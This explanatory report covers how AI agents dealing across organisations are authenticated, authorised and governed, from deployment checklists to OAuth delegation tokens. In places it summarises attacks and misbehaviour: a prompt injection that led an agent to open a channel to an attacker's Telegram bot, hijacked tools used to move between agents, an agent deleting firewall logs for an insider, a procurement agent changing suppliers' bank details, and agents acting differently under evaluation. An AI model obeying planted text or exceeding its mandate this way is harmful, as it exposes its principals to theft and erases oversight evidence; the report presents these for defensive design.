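# Trust, verification and authority for AI agents acting across organisations

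## How AI agents move from internal work to dealing with outsiders

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that works on a task in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, observes the result, and plans again until it finishes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from chatbots that only answer questions and from fixed workflows that call a language model. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it, known as the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results. A company can also build approval points into the harness, where the agent must stop until a person agrees.

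Companies first used agents mostly on their own documents, code and help-desk tickets. Agents now also negotiate with suppliers, shop for cardholders and send instructions to other companies' software. These dealings involve several parties. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deploying organisation puts the agent into use and controls its settings. A retailer that runs its own purchasing agent is both. When someone books a holiday through a technology firm's assistant, that person is the principal and the firm is the deploying organisation. The counterparty is the person, organisation or other agent that the agent deals with. A receiving service is a website, company or public body that an outside agent asks to do something.

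Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), draws on theories of organisation in which a principal hands over discretion because they lack time, expertise or information, and loses some control as a result. An assistive system helps a person decide but leaves the action to them, while an agentic system also takes the action, often in the background. Mateescu's example is Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which users can ask to reserve restaurants, buy tickets or organise travel while they do something else.

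### What has to be established when an agent books a trip

Suppose an employee asks the company's agent to book a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The agent finds a flight and asks the airline to sell it a ticket.

An airline that receives a request from a company's AI agent needs to know who is asking (authentication) and what the agent is allowed to do (authorisation). The agent might be allowed to buy an economy ticket for up to $800 on the company's account, for example, but not to change a colleague's booking. The airline can be certain which company the agent belongs to without knowing whether the company allowed a particular purchase.

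The employee could let the agent use their personal login. This is called impersonation. It works, but the airline's records will show only the employee, so nobody can later tell the employee's clicks from the agent's. Under delegation, the agent acts under its own identity with limited authority, and the records show both the agent and its principal. A mandate is the grant of authority that sets out what the agent may do, up to what limit and until when. If the conference moves online, the company can withdraw the mandate early, which is called revocation. This helps only if the airline or the agent learns of it before the purchase.

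The airline has no reason to take the agent's word for any of this, which is where digital signatures come in. The company holds a secret key and uses it to attach a cryptographic mark to the mandate. Only the holder of the key can produce the mark, and anyone can check it. If someone changes the limit from $800 to $8,000, the check fails. A digitally signed statement about identity or authority that others can check in this way is a credential. (In daily use the agent would usually present a short-lived pass derived from such a grant, an access token.)

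Reid and colleagues point out that when a company signs the log of its agent's actions, it commits itself to the log's accuracy but does not prove that the actions happened. Likewise, the signature on a mandate shows that the company issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is using it sensibly.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the gap with their own travel example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose, accurately but without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the contractor is a typical traveller, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. This could happen even if every identity in the chain were genuine and every permission valid. A form with compulsory fields would have helped, because an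 empty airport field would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation partly address this. The user must actively choose what to delegate, beyond accepting a platform's general terms, and must be able to take it back. The agent's authority must be limited, and the user must be able to reconstruct what it did and why, and to interrupt or refuse it. Mateescu adds that people who delegate constantly should keep enough practice to judge the work, which technical checks cannot ensure. These are normative proposals, and Mateescu does not test them on users.

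### The four stages

Agents work in four kinds of setting, which differ in who else is present and what rules bind them.

When AI agents work inside one organisation, that organisation governs every agent and every system they touch. For example, the Australian telecommunications company Telstra has run a trial in which agents detect an unplanned network outage and shift critical applications to healthy hardware. If an agent moves the wrong application, Telstra can see the mistake in its own logs, change the agent's permissions and move the application back.

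In the next setting, an agent represents a person or company to outsiders. For example, agents from the firm Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets. Reid and colleagues write that humans still negotiate for the suppliers, but expect both sides to use agents before long.

Agents can also work between organisations under shared rules. The clearest recent case is on Chinese phones, where Tencent began in June 2026 to let phone makers' voice assistants send messages and start calls in WeChat, its messaging and payments app. 黄 explains in *微信给AI手机留了一道门*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the assistant sends WeChat an instruction, and WeChat carries it out and returns the result, so the assistant never operates the app itself. 韦 and 张 (2026) reported in *发微信不用再点开了？*, for the Beijing News, that the two sides communicate through Agent2Agent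 (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents, and that users must give permission when they first open the feature.

In December 2025, without such an agreement, ByteDance previewed its Doubao assistant on a prototype phone, where it could work across other companies' apps. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Tencent's WeChat blocked the assistant two days later over security concerns, and that ByteDance then switched off the features that controlled WeChat. The tasks were very similar in both cases, but Tencent accepted the version in which it decided what an outside assistant could ask for.

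Agents on open networks have no shared rules to sign up to. In the AI Village, a Sage project that has run for more than a year, AI agents with lasting memory were asked to interact with agents elsewhere on the internet. They built a public code repository as a contact point, wrote files that other agents could read to find them, and listed themselves in public agent registries. Nobody vouches for whoever responds to them. The project is more an experiment than a business, and few firms have anything comparable.

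When a company's agent starts dealing with outsiders, the company can no longer see how the other side works, change it, or undo every action on its own. Walmart can inspect its own agent's instructions, but not a supplier's reasoning or the settings of any software the supplier uses. A phone maker unhappy with how WeChat handles an instruction has to negotiate with Tencent. The company in the Sydney example can cancel an internal travel request whenever it likes, but once the airline has sold a non-refundable ticket, getting the money back depends on the airline's goodwill, the contract or a court, and takes far longer than the agent took to buy the ticket.

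Shared rules can partly make up for each loss. Participants can agree to keep logs that everyone may check, to test their agents together, and to allow a cancellation period. On an open network, these measures are also missing unless strangers have each chosen to adopt the same ones.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework, either negotiated among themselves or dictated by a marketplace or platform. In *open environments*, no central body governs the interaction.

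The basis for trust differs between tiers. An organisation can trust its own agents because it knows where they came from and how it set them up. In a federation, a company does not know the other members' agents directly, so it relies on the framework and on the other members being bound by it. Outside any such framework, a company has to verify each claim itself and has no basis for trusting claims it cannot verify. A counterparty's good behaviour so far is poor evidence that it can be trusted, because a hostile one can behave well until the stakes are high.

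| Stage | Tier | Ground for trust | Who can correct a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | Singular governance | Provenance | The deploying organisation alone |
| Representing a person or company to outsiders | Federated or open | Mediation, verification or nothing | Depends on whether an agreement covers both sides |
| Between organisations under shared rules | Federated governance | Mediation | Each organisation for its own agents, the framework for what passes between them |
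| On open networks | Open environments | Verification or nothing | Each organisation for its own agents; the rest takes collective action |

An agent that represents someone doesn't belong to a single tier, because the tier depends on who it is dealing with. For example, a business may have a service agent that answers customers' agents. If a customer has logged in and agreed to the terms of use, the arrangement is federated, and the business sets the rules. If the visitor is anonymous, the arrangement is open. Reid and colleagues also treat it as open when a customer has logged in but can't be relied on to keep to the terms. The service agent can therefore switch tiers within a minute without any change to its settings.

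Their examples split in the same way. They list Walmart's negotiations as federated, because they take place under a standing agreement, and Mastercard's Agent Pay under open environments. Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards authorise an agent to buy things, while the merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase. Classifying it as open is debatable. The agent may shop anywhere on the web, but a card network is a mediating party with rules for merchants and banks, so the search looks open and the payment looks federated. The tiers are therefore more useful for classifying each link than a whole product.

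### How far deployment had got by late 2026

To describe how agents were being used in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. They found that two kinds of agent dominated. The first were internal productivity agents, such as coding and research assistants, whose output a person can review or a program can test. The second were tightly restricted customer-facing agents, which extract data from submitted documents or answer queries from a fixed handbook. Agents connected by design were rare, and they had yet to see an organisation deliberately link agents across several of its own business functions through explicit protocols, let alone link them to another firm's. The sample is small (they thank ten people for the consultations), and they describe their findings as a snapshot.

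Survey evidence from half a year earlier is consistent with this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 92.5% of deployed agents mainly served humans (52.2% employees and 40.3% external customers), while only 7.5% mainly served other software. The paper's case studies suggest that firms often chose internal users on purpose, because errors stayed inside the organisation and an engineer could step in.

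Companies that sell the infrastructure describe this shift as further along. *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026) collects views from Google Cloud's technology office. One member writes that enterprise agents already collaborate with agents that partners and suppliers own, and another calls such work "a basic operational expectation". But the concrete examples are code review at Google, document review at law firms, and trading and risk management at financial firms, and none describes two companies' agents dealing with each other.

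Adoption figures for A2A need similar care, because an organisation can support the standard without running a live link to another firm, and production use can be entirely internal. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes the data company Eon using A2A to connect parts of its own assistant, and notes that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. That is a nuisance between colleagues' tools, but a request between companies would not identify the principal it was made for.

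Later evidence changes this picture only for phones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reported in August that Huawei had made A2A the standard link between its assistant Celia and agents inside apps. In June about half of the phone maker Honor's active devices could already use the WeChat feature, according to a source of 韦 and 张. So links between companies do exist at consumer scale, but they carry only messages and calls, not payments. WeChat's own AI agent was still a prototype in June, so the WeChat link seems to connect an agent to a tightly restricted app more than to another agent.

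Elsewhere, agents have spread widely without gaining much freedom to act. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that more than 50% of organisations had deployed agents in June. By November, 79% of respondents to a survey by the services firm Genpact reported having agents in production, but only 20% reported using them broadly and consistently across functions, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take any action.

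There are even signs of retreat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's July survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 75% either let some changes go into live systems on automated checks alone or were building towards that within a year. In August it was 56%. Nineteen points is a lot for company policy to move in one month, and differences in who answered may explain part of the drop.

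### Entering a stage by choice or by accident

Organisations do not have to go through the four stages in order, though vendors often present them as a sequence from internal tools to networks of companies. From its first day, a start-up can sell an agent that works on the open web. A consumer can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, and send it to deal with airlines and customer-service desks without any risk department having reviewed it. A large company will often be in several stages at once. An agent at a later stage is also not necessarily more independent. One that only reads prices on strangers' websites is on an open network but can do very little, while Telstra's internal agents reroute a live network.

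Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there, not by having the technical capability, but their own cases show that it can also enter without choosing to. A service built for human customers changes tier when a customer sends an agent instead, whether or not the business notices. An agent can also move its organisation into another tier by following a link from a counterparty or switching to a channel the counterparty proposes. The dealing then leaves the environment that the rules cover, which Reid and colleagues call substrate escape. Security researchers at Zenity Labs demonstrated it with a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The planted text made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection, after which the agent accepted and answered messages from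 an attacker's bot on Telegram, although its owner had not decided to deal with strangers.

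## Deciding what an agent may do before it is deployed

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent could look up orders, read complaints, draft replies and send money back to customers' cards. Before it starts work, someone at the shop has to decide which of these it may do alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never do.

Three sets of guidance from 2026 deal with this decision. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful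 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May with partner agencies from across the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, is the most detailed of the three on authorisation.

### Six decisions, in order

The three documents support a procedure of six decisions. Before making any of them, the shop should ask whether it needs an agent at all. The World Economic Forum suggests asking whether you can define success without specifying every step. A refund for an unopened item returned within 14 days follows fixed rules, so ordinary software can handle it. An agent could help with a task that is harder to script, such as working out from a complaint and two photographs whether the courier or the customer broke a vase.

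The shop then lists every action the agent's tools allow. If the payment tool can also change a customer's card details, that action belongs on the list even if nobody plans for the agent to use it. IMDA calls this list the agent's action-space and distinguishes it from autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps.

Next, the shop asks who governs each party the agent can reach. It governs its own staff and its order database, but not its customers, the courier or the payment company. The World Economic Forum sorts deployments into three levels on this basis: one organisation, several organisations on one platform, and several platforms with no central authority. These levels closely match the tiers of Reid and colleagues.

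For each action, the shop also has to ask whether it can be undone and, just as important, who can undo it. IMDA notes that an agent can easily move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, while an email to an outsider is harder to take back, and a sale or contract creates obligations that remain after the mistake. The shop can correct its own order records in a minute, but it can recover money sent to the wrong customer only if that customer or a bank cooperates.

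The shop can now set the permitted scope by marking each action as allowed, allowed with approval, or prohibited. IMDA recommends enforcing these limits in software wherever possible, because an agent might not follow its written instructions. If the refund limit is $200, the payment tool should reject a $201 refund, whatever reason the agent gives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

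Someone then has to be responsible for the result. The World Economic Forum uses two main roles. The deployment owner answers for what the agent does, and the risk owner approves the authority it gets. It makes sense to give these roles to different people, because a manager whose costs the agent will cut has a motive to believe it is safe.

Finally, the shop should write down before launch what evidence would justify widening the agent's scope, and what would make it narrow the scope again. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to set the pass mark just below them.

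Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, did something similar for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences, but the case study gives no error rate, so it is better evidence that the procedure is practical than that it is safe.

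### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

The World Economic Forum found that organisations can usually describe what an agent is able to do, but struggle to say what it is authorised to do in a particular job. To address this, it proposes the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record with seven sections. Each record covers one deployment, so if the shop used the same agent for staff and customers, it would need two records.

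Here is how the shop might fill one in for a refund agent that only staff can use. The entries and figures are illustrative.

| Section | What the organisation records | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, tasks in and out of scope, when to escalate, and the deployment owner | Handles refunds, passes legal threats to a manager; owner is the head of customer service |
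| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, jurisdictions and deployment level | Support staff only; reads orders and payments; one organisation |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, and those with serious effects | Pays up to $200 alone, more with approval; never changes card details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Payment tool rejects refunds over $200 without a supervisor's code |
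| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests to pass before release, and before any increase in authority | 500 past cases to which staff know the right answer |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live activity, failures, and every change to the system | Weekly count of refunds that staff had to correct |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation cadence | Who approved the deployment, and when they must look again | Review every six months, or whenever the agent gets a new tool |

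The most important part of Section C is its register of consequential events, which are actions with significant legal, financial, security or similar effects. For each one, the organisation records why it matters, whether it is reversible, where the agent must stop, who approves it, and where the case goes if the approver is unsure. A refund of more than $200 would have an entry.

The World Economic Forum also gives a completion test for each section. For example, Section D is complete at the design stage only when every limit in Section C is backed by a technical control and no critical limit relies solely on another AI system to check it. Before the agent goes live, the organisation must also have tested that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely.

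Organisations fill in the record in three phases. Before building anything, they complete Sections A to C and design Sections D and E. They then put the controls in place, run the tests, switch on monitoring and sign. Once the agent is live, they keep the record up to date, and a change to the agent's tools, scope or setting can require new approval. An agent that an employee builds for their own use also needs a record once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions.

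The ACAP makes an organisation write down decisions that it might otherwise leave unsettled. But the organisation still has to decide how many test cases are enough and what error rate it can accept, which are the hardest numbers to set. The World Economic Forum calls the profile an early contribution and reports no results from organisations that have used it.

### Where the three sets of guidance agree and differ

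All three recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, treating irreversible actions more strictly, and having a person approve the most serious ones. They also recommend starting small and continuing to monitor the agent after launch.

The main disagreement is about which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the controls are strong enough. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3, which handles salaries and makes bank transfers inside secure hardware that blocks any action outside the agent's mandate. Payroll is sensitive, so this use is hard to reconcile with the Five Eyes advice even if the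 hardware is good.

The Five Eyes agencies also advise on when people should approve high-impact actions, even though agents are meant to do only low-risk work. This is partly because an agent approved for a low-risk task can end up doing riskier work. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to avoid delays and checks its permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

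The documents also suit different jobs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's is strongest on how attackers get in. IMDA's is best for scoring a proposal, because it separates what makes a failure worse (such as access to sensitive data) from what makes one more likely (such as a complex task). Version 1.5 added two factors, the complexity of the whole system and reliance on agents that an outside supplier provides or runs. IMDA's document also has a chapter on users, who need to know what an agent can do and should keep enough skill to work without it. An organisation could reasonably use the Five Eyes advice to rule proposals out, IMDA's factors to score the rest, and the ACAP to record its decisions.

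### When the customer is also an agent

An owner can easily get the second decision wrong by misjudging who is on the other side. A shop might classify its customer-service agent as internal because it expects only people to write in. Once a customer sends an agent instead, the deployment is at a later stage than its owner thinks. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake and report that consumer agents are starting to use customer-facing services, but they don't measure how often the mistake happens.

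Limits that work for people can fail against software. A person who is refused a refund might try again once or twice, but an agent could try 300 different explanations overnight or open 50 conversations at once. A refund limit of $50 per conversation would then do little to protect the shop, which would also need a limit per account and per day. The customer's agent might also pass on a prompt injection from something it has read, without the customer knowing.

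The ACAP should catch this in principle, since Section B lists the users and a change of context triggers a new review, but only if somebody notices the change. It is safer to ask at the outset who or what could be on the other side of the interaction, and to assume that this includes agents unless something reliably keeps them out.

Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents internally and gives them access to as much company information as possible. It was more careful with its first agent for outsiders, which it gave a separate, restricted set of information. Employees also checked incoming messages before they reached the agent. The company expects to drop this manual check as the agent improves. A business that receives many messages could hardly check each one by hand, even at first.

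### Agents whose actions nobody can list

Ordinary risk assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong. The assessor estimates how likely and how harmful each item is, then adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. This works quite well for a refund agent with four tools. It is much harder for an agent that operates a computer through the screen and keyboard, because the agent can do almost anything a person could do on that computer, and the assessor can't list everything that could go wrong.

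An agent with ten tools that takes twenty steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of tool calls, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways, which makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment. In their example, an agent has permission to install security patches across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that the security team might need.

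Testing helps, but the agencies note that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation and that small changes in wording can alter the results. An action that would pass most risk assessments, such as filling in a form, can also cause harm. When Google and Singaporean government bodies tested a computer-using agent on applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the form didn't need.

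One response is to narrow the agent's scope until the list is short enough to assess. OCBC's private bank did this with a system that drafts reports on where clients' wealth comes from. Its agents extract information, write and check, but they can't start a task themselves or decide anything about a client. A narrow scope limits the damage even from mistakes nobody predicted. But as Reid and colleagues observe, a tightly restricted agent is also less able to solve problems. With enough restrictions, it becomes an ordinary workflow that uses a language model.

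Another response is to approve plans instead of agents. The agent proposes its steps for a particular task, and a person accepts or edits them before it starts. IMDA suggests this for complex cases. This is appealing because the person only has to read one plan, not every plan the agent might make. But an agent can depart from its plan when something unexpected happens, so approval means little unless software blocks steps that weren't in the approved plan. Reviewing plans also takes someone's time for every task, which may be worthwhile for moving a company's customer database but probably isn't for a $15 refund.

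The third option is to widen authority as a record builds up. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began using coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own employees, on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved tools. It has since begun extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

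A good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the refund agent makes 1,000 refunds without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 30 serious errors in the next 10,000 refunds. That estimate assumes the next 10,000 refunds resemble the first 1,000. They won't if the shop raises the limit from $50 to $2,000, because a higher limit attracts people who wouldn't have bothered with $50. A new version of the underlying model also makes the old record weaker evidence, which is why the World Economic Forum ties test results to a specific configuration.

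We give new employees more responsibility as they prove themselves, but those who steal can lose their jobs, their reputations and possibly their liberty. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, and this is a deeper objection to widening its authority in the same way. They add that an organisation may run many copies of the same agent, so a flaw that would affect one employee can appear in every copy at once. The World Economic Forum, which compares deploying an agent to hiring an employee, concedes that the comparison covers only the structure of the process.

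I think this objection is right about trust but doesn't rule out track records.

Engineers certify lifts on the basis of tests and inspections, even though lifts can't be deterred from failing. An agent's record can similarly show that it is reliable under certain conditions, but not that it would behave well under others. Customers can also try to talk an agent into things, which isn't a risk with lifts, so an agent's record needs a larger safety margin. The organisation can still stop losses by withdrawing the agent's authority quickly, even though this doesn't punish the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

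Of the three responses, narrowing the scope should come first, because it is the only one that works without predicting what the agent will do. A track record can then justify loosening particular limits, and plan approval suits rare, high-stakes tasks.

### One refund agent in three settings

The shop's refund agent shows how much the setting matters. Its model and instructions stay the same throughout, and all figures are illustrative.

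| | Staff only | Known customers | Anyone online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make requests | Support staff | Logged-in customers or their agents | Any person or agent |
| What the agent can read | All orders | That customer's orders | The public refund policy |
| Refund without approval | Up to $200 | Up to $50 | None |
| Refund with approval | Up to $1,000 | Up to $200 | None; it opens a case for staff |
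| Cap on refunds without approval | $5,000 a day | $100 per account a month, $2,000 a day overall | $0 |

The shop knows which member of staff made each request and can correct or discipline them, so it can set a fairly high limit for staff. Known customers have accepted the shop's terms, but the shop can't see what software they use or easily recover a payment from them. A customer's agent that obtained 400 refunds of $50 overnight would cost the shop $20,000 without the caps, but they limit it to $100 and limit even an attacker with hundreds of accounts to $2,000 a day. The shop's agent can explain the policy to anonymous visitors and record their complaints, but a person must establish who they are before the shop pays them anything.

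An agent's good record in one setting doesn't show that it will do well in another. A year of accurate refunds for staff is useful evidence that the agent understands the refund policy, but the staff weren't trying to trick it. Before raising the customer limit from $50 to $100, the shop would want both a record of refunds to customers and tests in which hostile agents try to get money they aren't owed.

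The three versions also need to run separately. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool that a company has connected to its customer-support agent. Because the system relies on old permission checks instead of making new ones, the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If the shop's public agent could reach the staff version's payment tool, its $0 limit would offer little protection.

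## Identity and permissions for agents inside one organisation

An organisation has to give each agent its own identity before it can enforce that agent's limits. The shop's $200 refund limit, for example, works only if the payment tool can distinguish the refund agent from the employee it works for. If the agent logs in as a supervisor, the tool applies the supervisor's limit, and the agent can pay out more than its owner intended.

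### Why an agent shouldn't use its user's login

For example, a finance manager named Maria might want an agent to prepare a report on overdue invoices. Her account lets her read all 40,000 of her company's invoices, approve payments of up to $20,000 and look up her team's salaries. The quickest way to get the agent started is to give it her login.

The agent only needs to read invoices and save a report, but now it can also approve payments. The company can't remove that permission from the agent without removing it from Maria. Her permissions were also reasonable for a person, who would rarely try everything her account allows. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents can try many routes to a goal, much faster than people, and that an agent with broad access might delete an entire dataset along the way.

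Sharing the login is also impersonation, so the records would show only Maria. She could blame the agent for her own mistake, or be unable to show that a $15,000 payment wasn't hers. NIST notes that this matters particularly for financial transactions and health information, where organisations need proof of who did what.

Some developers give the agent an API key, which is a long password for software. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under her user account is no better, because the computer treats the agent's commands as hers.

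### Delegation step by step

OAuth is the standard that lets one application use your account in another without knowing your password. For example, Deville, in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, an article for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes how it lets the chat service Slack read a Google calendar. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, added a way to trade existing tokens for a new one. This standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets Maria's agent work for her under its own name:

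1. Maria signs in to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens, and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent proves its own identity. With SPIFFE, one framework for this, the company's infrastructure checks which program is running and gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity.
3. The agent sends both proofs of identity to the authorisation server and requests a new token for one service, with specific permissions.
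4. The server checks both proofs, and whether company policy lets this agent do this for Maria. If so, it signs and issues the new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the invoice service, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and logs both names.

The new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "sub": "maria",
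  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1796638500
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) field names the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" (actor) field identifies the agent using that authority, and the "sub" inside it gives the agent's own name. The other fields give the issuer ("iss"), the only service that should accept the token ("aud"), what the token permits ("scope") and when it expires ("exp"). The expiry time is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:15 UTC on 7 December 2026.

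If the agent misbehaves, the company can find its actions in the log and switch it off without locking Maria out.

But using the standard doesn't guarantee delegation. The agent's proof of identity is optional in a token exchange, and without it the server can issue a token that contains only Maria's name. This is impersonation again, and Deville writes that OAuth tokens mostly work this way in practice. Anyone evaluating an agent system can check for delegation by looking for the "act" field in a token.

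A thief could also copy the token and use it until 10:15, because an ordinary token works for whoever holds it. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires the agent to also sign each request with a secret key. A thief who has the token but not the key can't use it.

### Shrinking authority along a chain

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Maria's report agent might ask a data agent to find the overdue invoices, and the data agent might ask a chart agent to plot the monthly totals. Each agent should receive only the authority it needs, and never more than the agent that called it has. Researchers call this attenuation. Here is how it could work, with illustrative figures:

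| | What it may do | What it may reach | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Read invoices, approve payments, save reports | All 40,000 invoices | When her role changes |
| Report agent | Read invoices, save one report | 6,000 invoices from her region | 10:15 |
| Data agent | Read invoices | 300 overdue invoices from that region | 10:10 |
| Chart agent | Read one table | 12 monthly totals, without customer names | 10:05 |

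The chart agent should be able to do only what Maria's own permissions and the grants to all three agents allow. If A<sub>0</sub> is what Maria may do, and A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and A<sub>3</sub> are the three grants, the chart agent's authority should be A<sub>0</sub> ∩ A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub> ∩ A<sub>3</sub>. Then, if the data agent carelessly grants the chart agent access to every invoice, the chart agent still can't reach more than the 300 that the data agent could.

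RFC 8693 can record this chain. At each hand-over, the next agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the server puts the earlier actors inside the new "act" field:

```json
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "chart-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "data-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request. Under the standard, services may not use the earlier actors to decide on access, so they are listed only for the record. The standard also leaves permissions to the authorisation server and doesn't require each new token to have narrower permissions than the last, so the company has to set that rule itself.

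Another approach builds the rule into the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system that uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further. The issuer starts with a code *s* that it computes from a secret key. To add a restriction *c*, such as "overdue invoices only", the holder computes a new code HMAC(*s*, *c*) and passes that on instead of *s*. The function HMAC is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the next agent can add restrictions but can't recover *s* to remove one. The service knows the secret key, so it can check the token by recomputing the whole sequence of codes. Agents therefore don't need to contact the authorisation server at every hand-over.

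Limits on quantities need more care. If an agent with a $1,000 budget gives each of three sub-agents a $1,000 limit, no sub-agent has more than its parent, but together they can spend $3,000. Preventing this requires a running total of what they all spend. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each be allowed to spend the same $1,000.

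An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends giving a sub-agent strictly fewer permissions than its parent. This is a good default but too strict as a rule, because a parent that can read only one file must be able to pass on that permission. An agent may also need a permission that the agent delegating to it lacks. In the article's own payment example, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank account. This is safe if the banking agent makes only payments that it can verify the payer has authorised.

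### Shared accounts and confused deputies

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose developers, short of time, reuse an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have to piece together what happened from chat transcripts and tool logs.

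When several agents share an account, the company can't tell which agent took an action or stop just one of them. Deville estimates that 100 employees, each running ten instances a day of three AI assistants, would run 3,000 agent instances daily. If those instances share credentials and one leaks data, the company may have to shut them all down. Signs of a shared account include unrelated jobs running under it at the same time, nobody being able to name its owner, and a cancelled token stopping work in another department.

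Separate identities don't by themselves prevent the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose an HR agent can read all salaries because the payroll team needs it to. A junior designer asks it to compare pay across the design team, and it does. The designer had no permission to see those salaries, but the payroll database checked only the agent's permissions.

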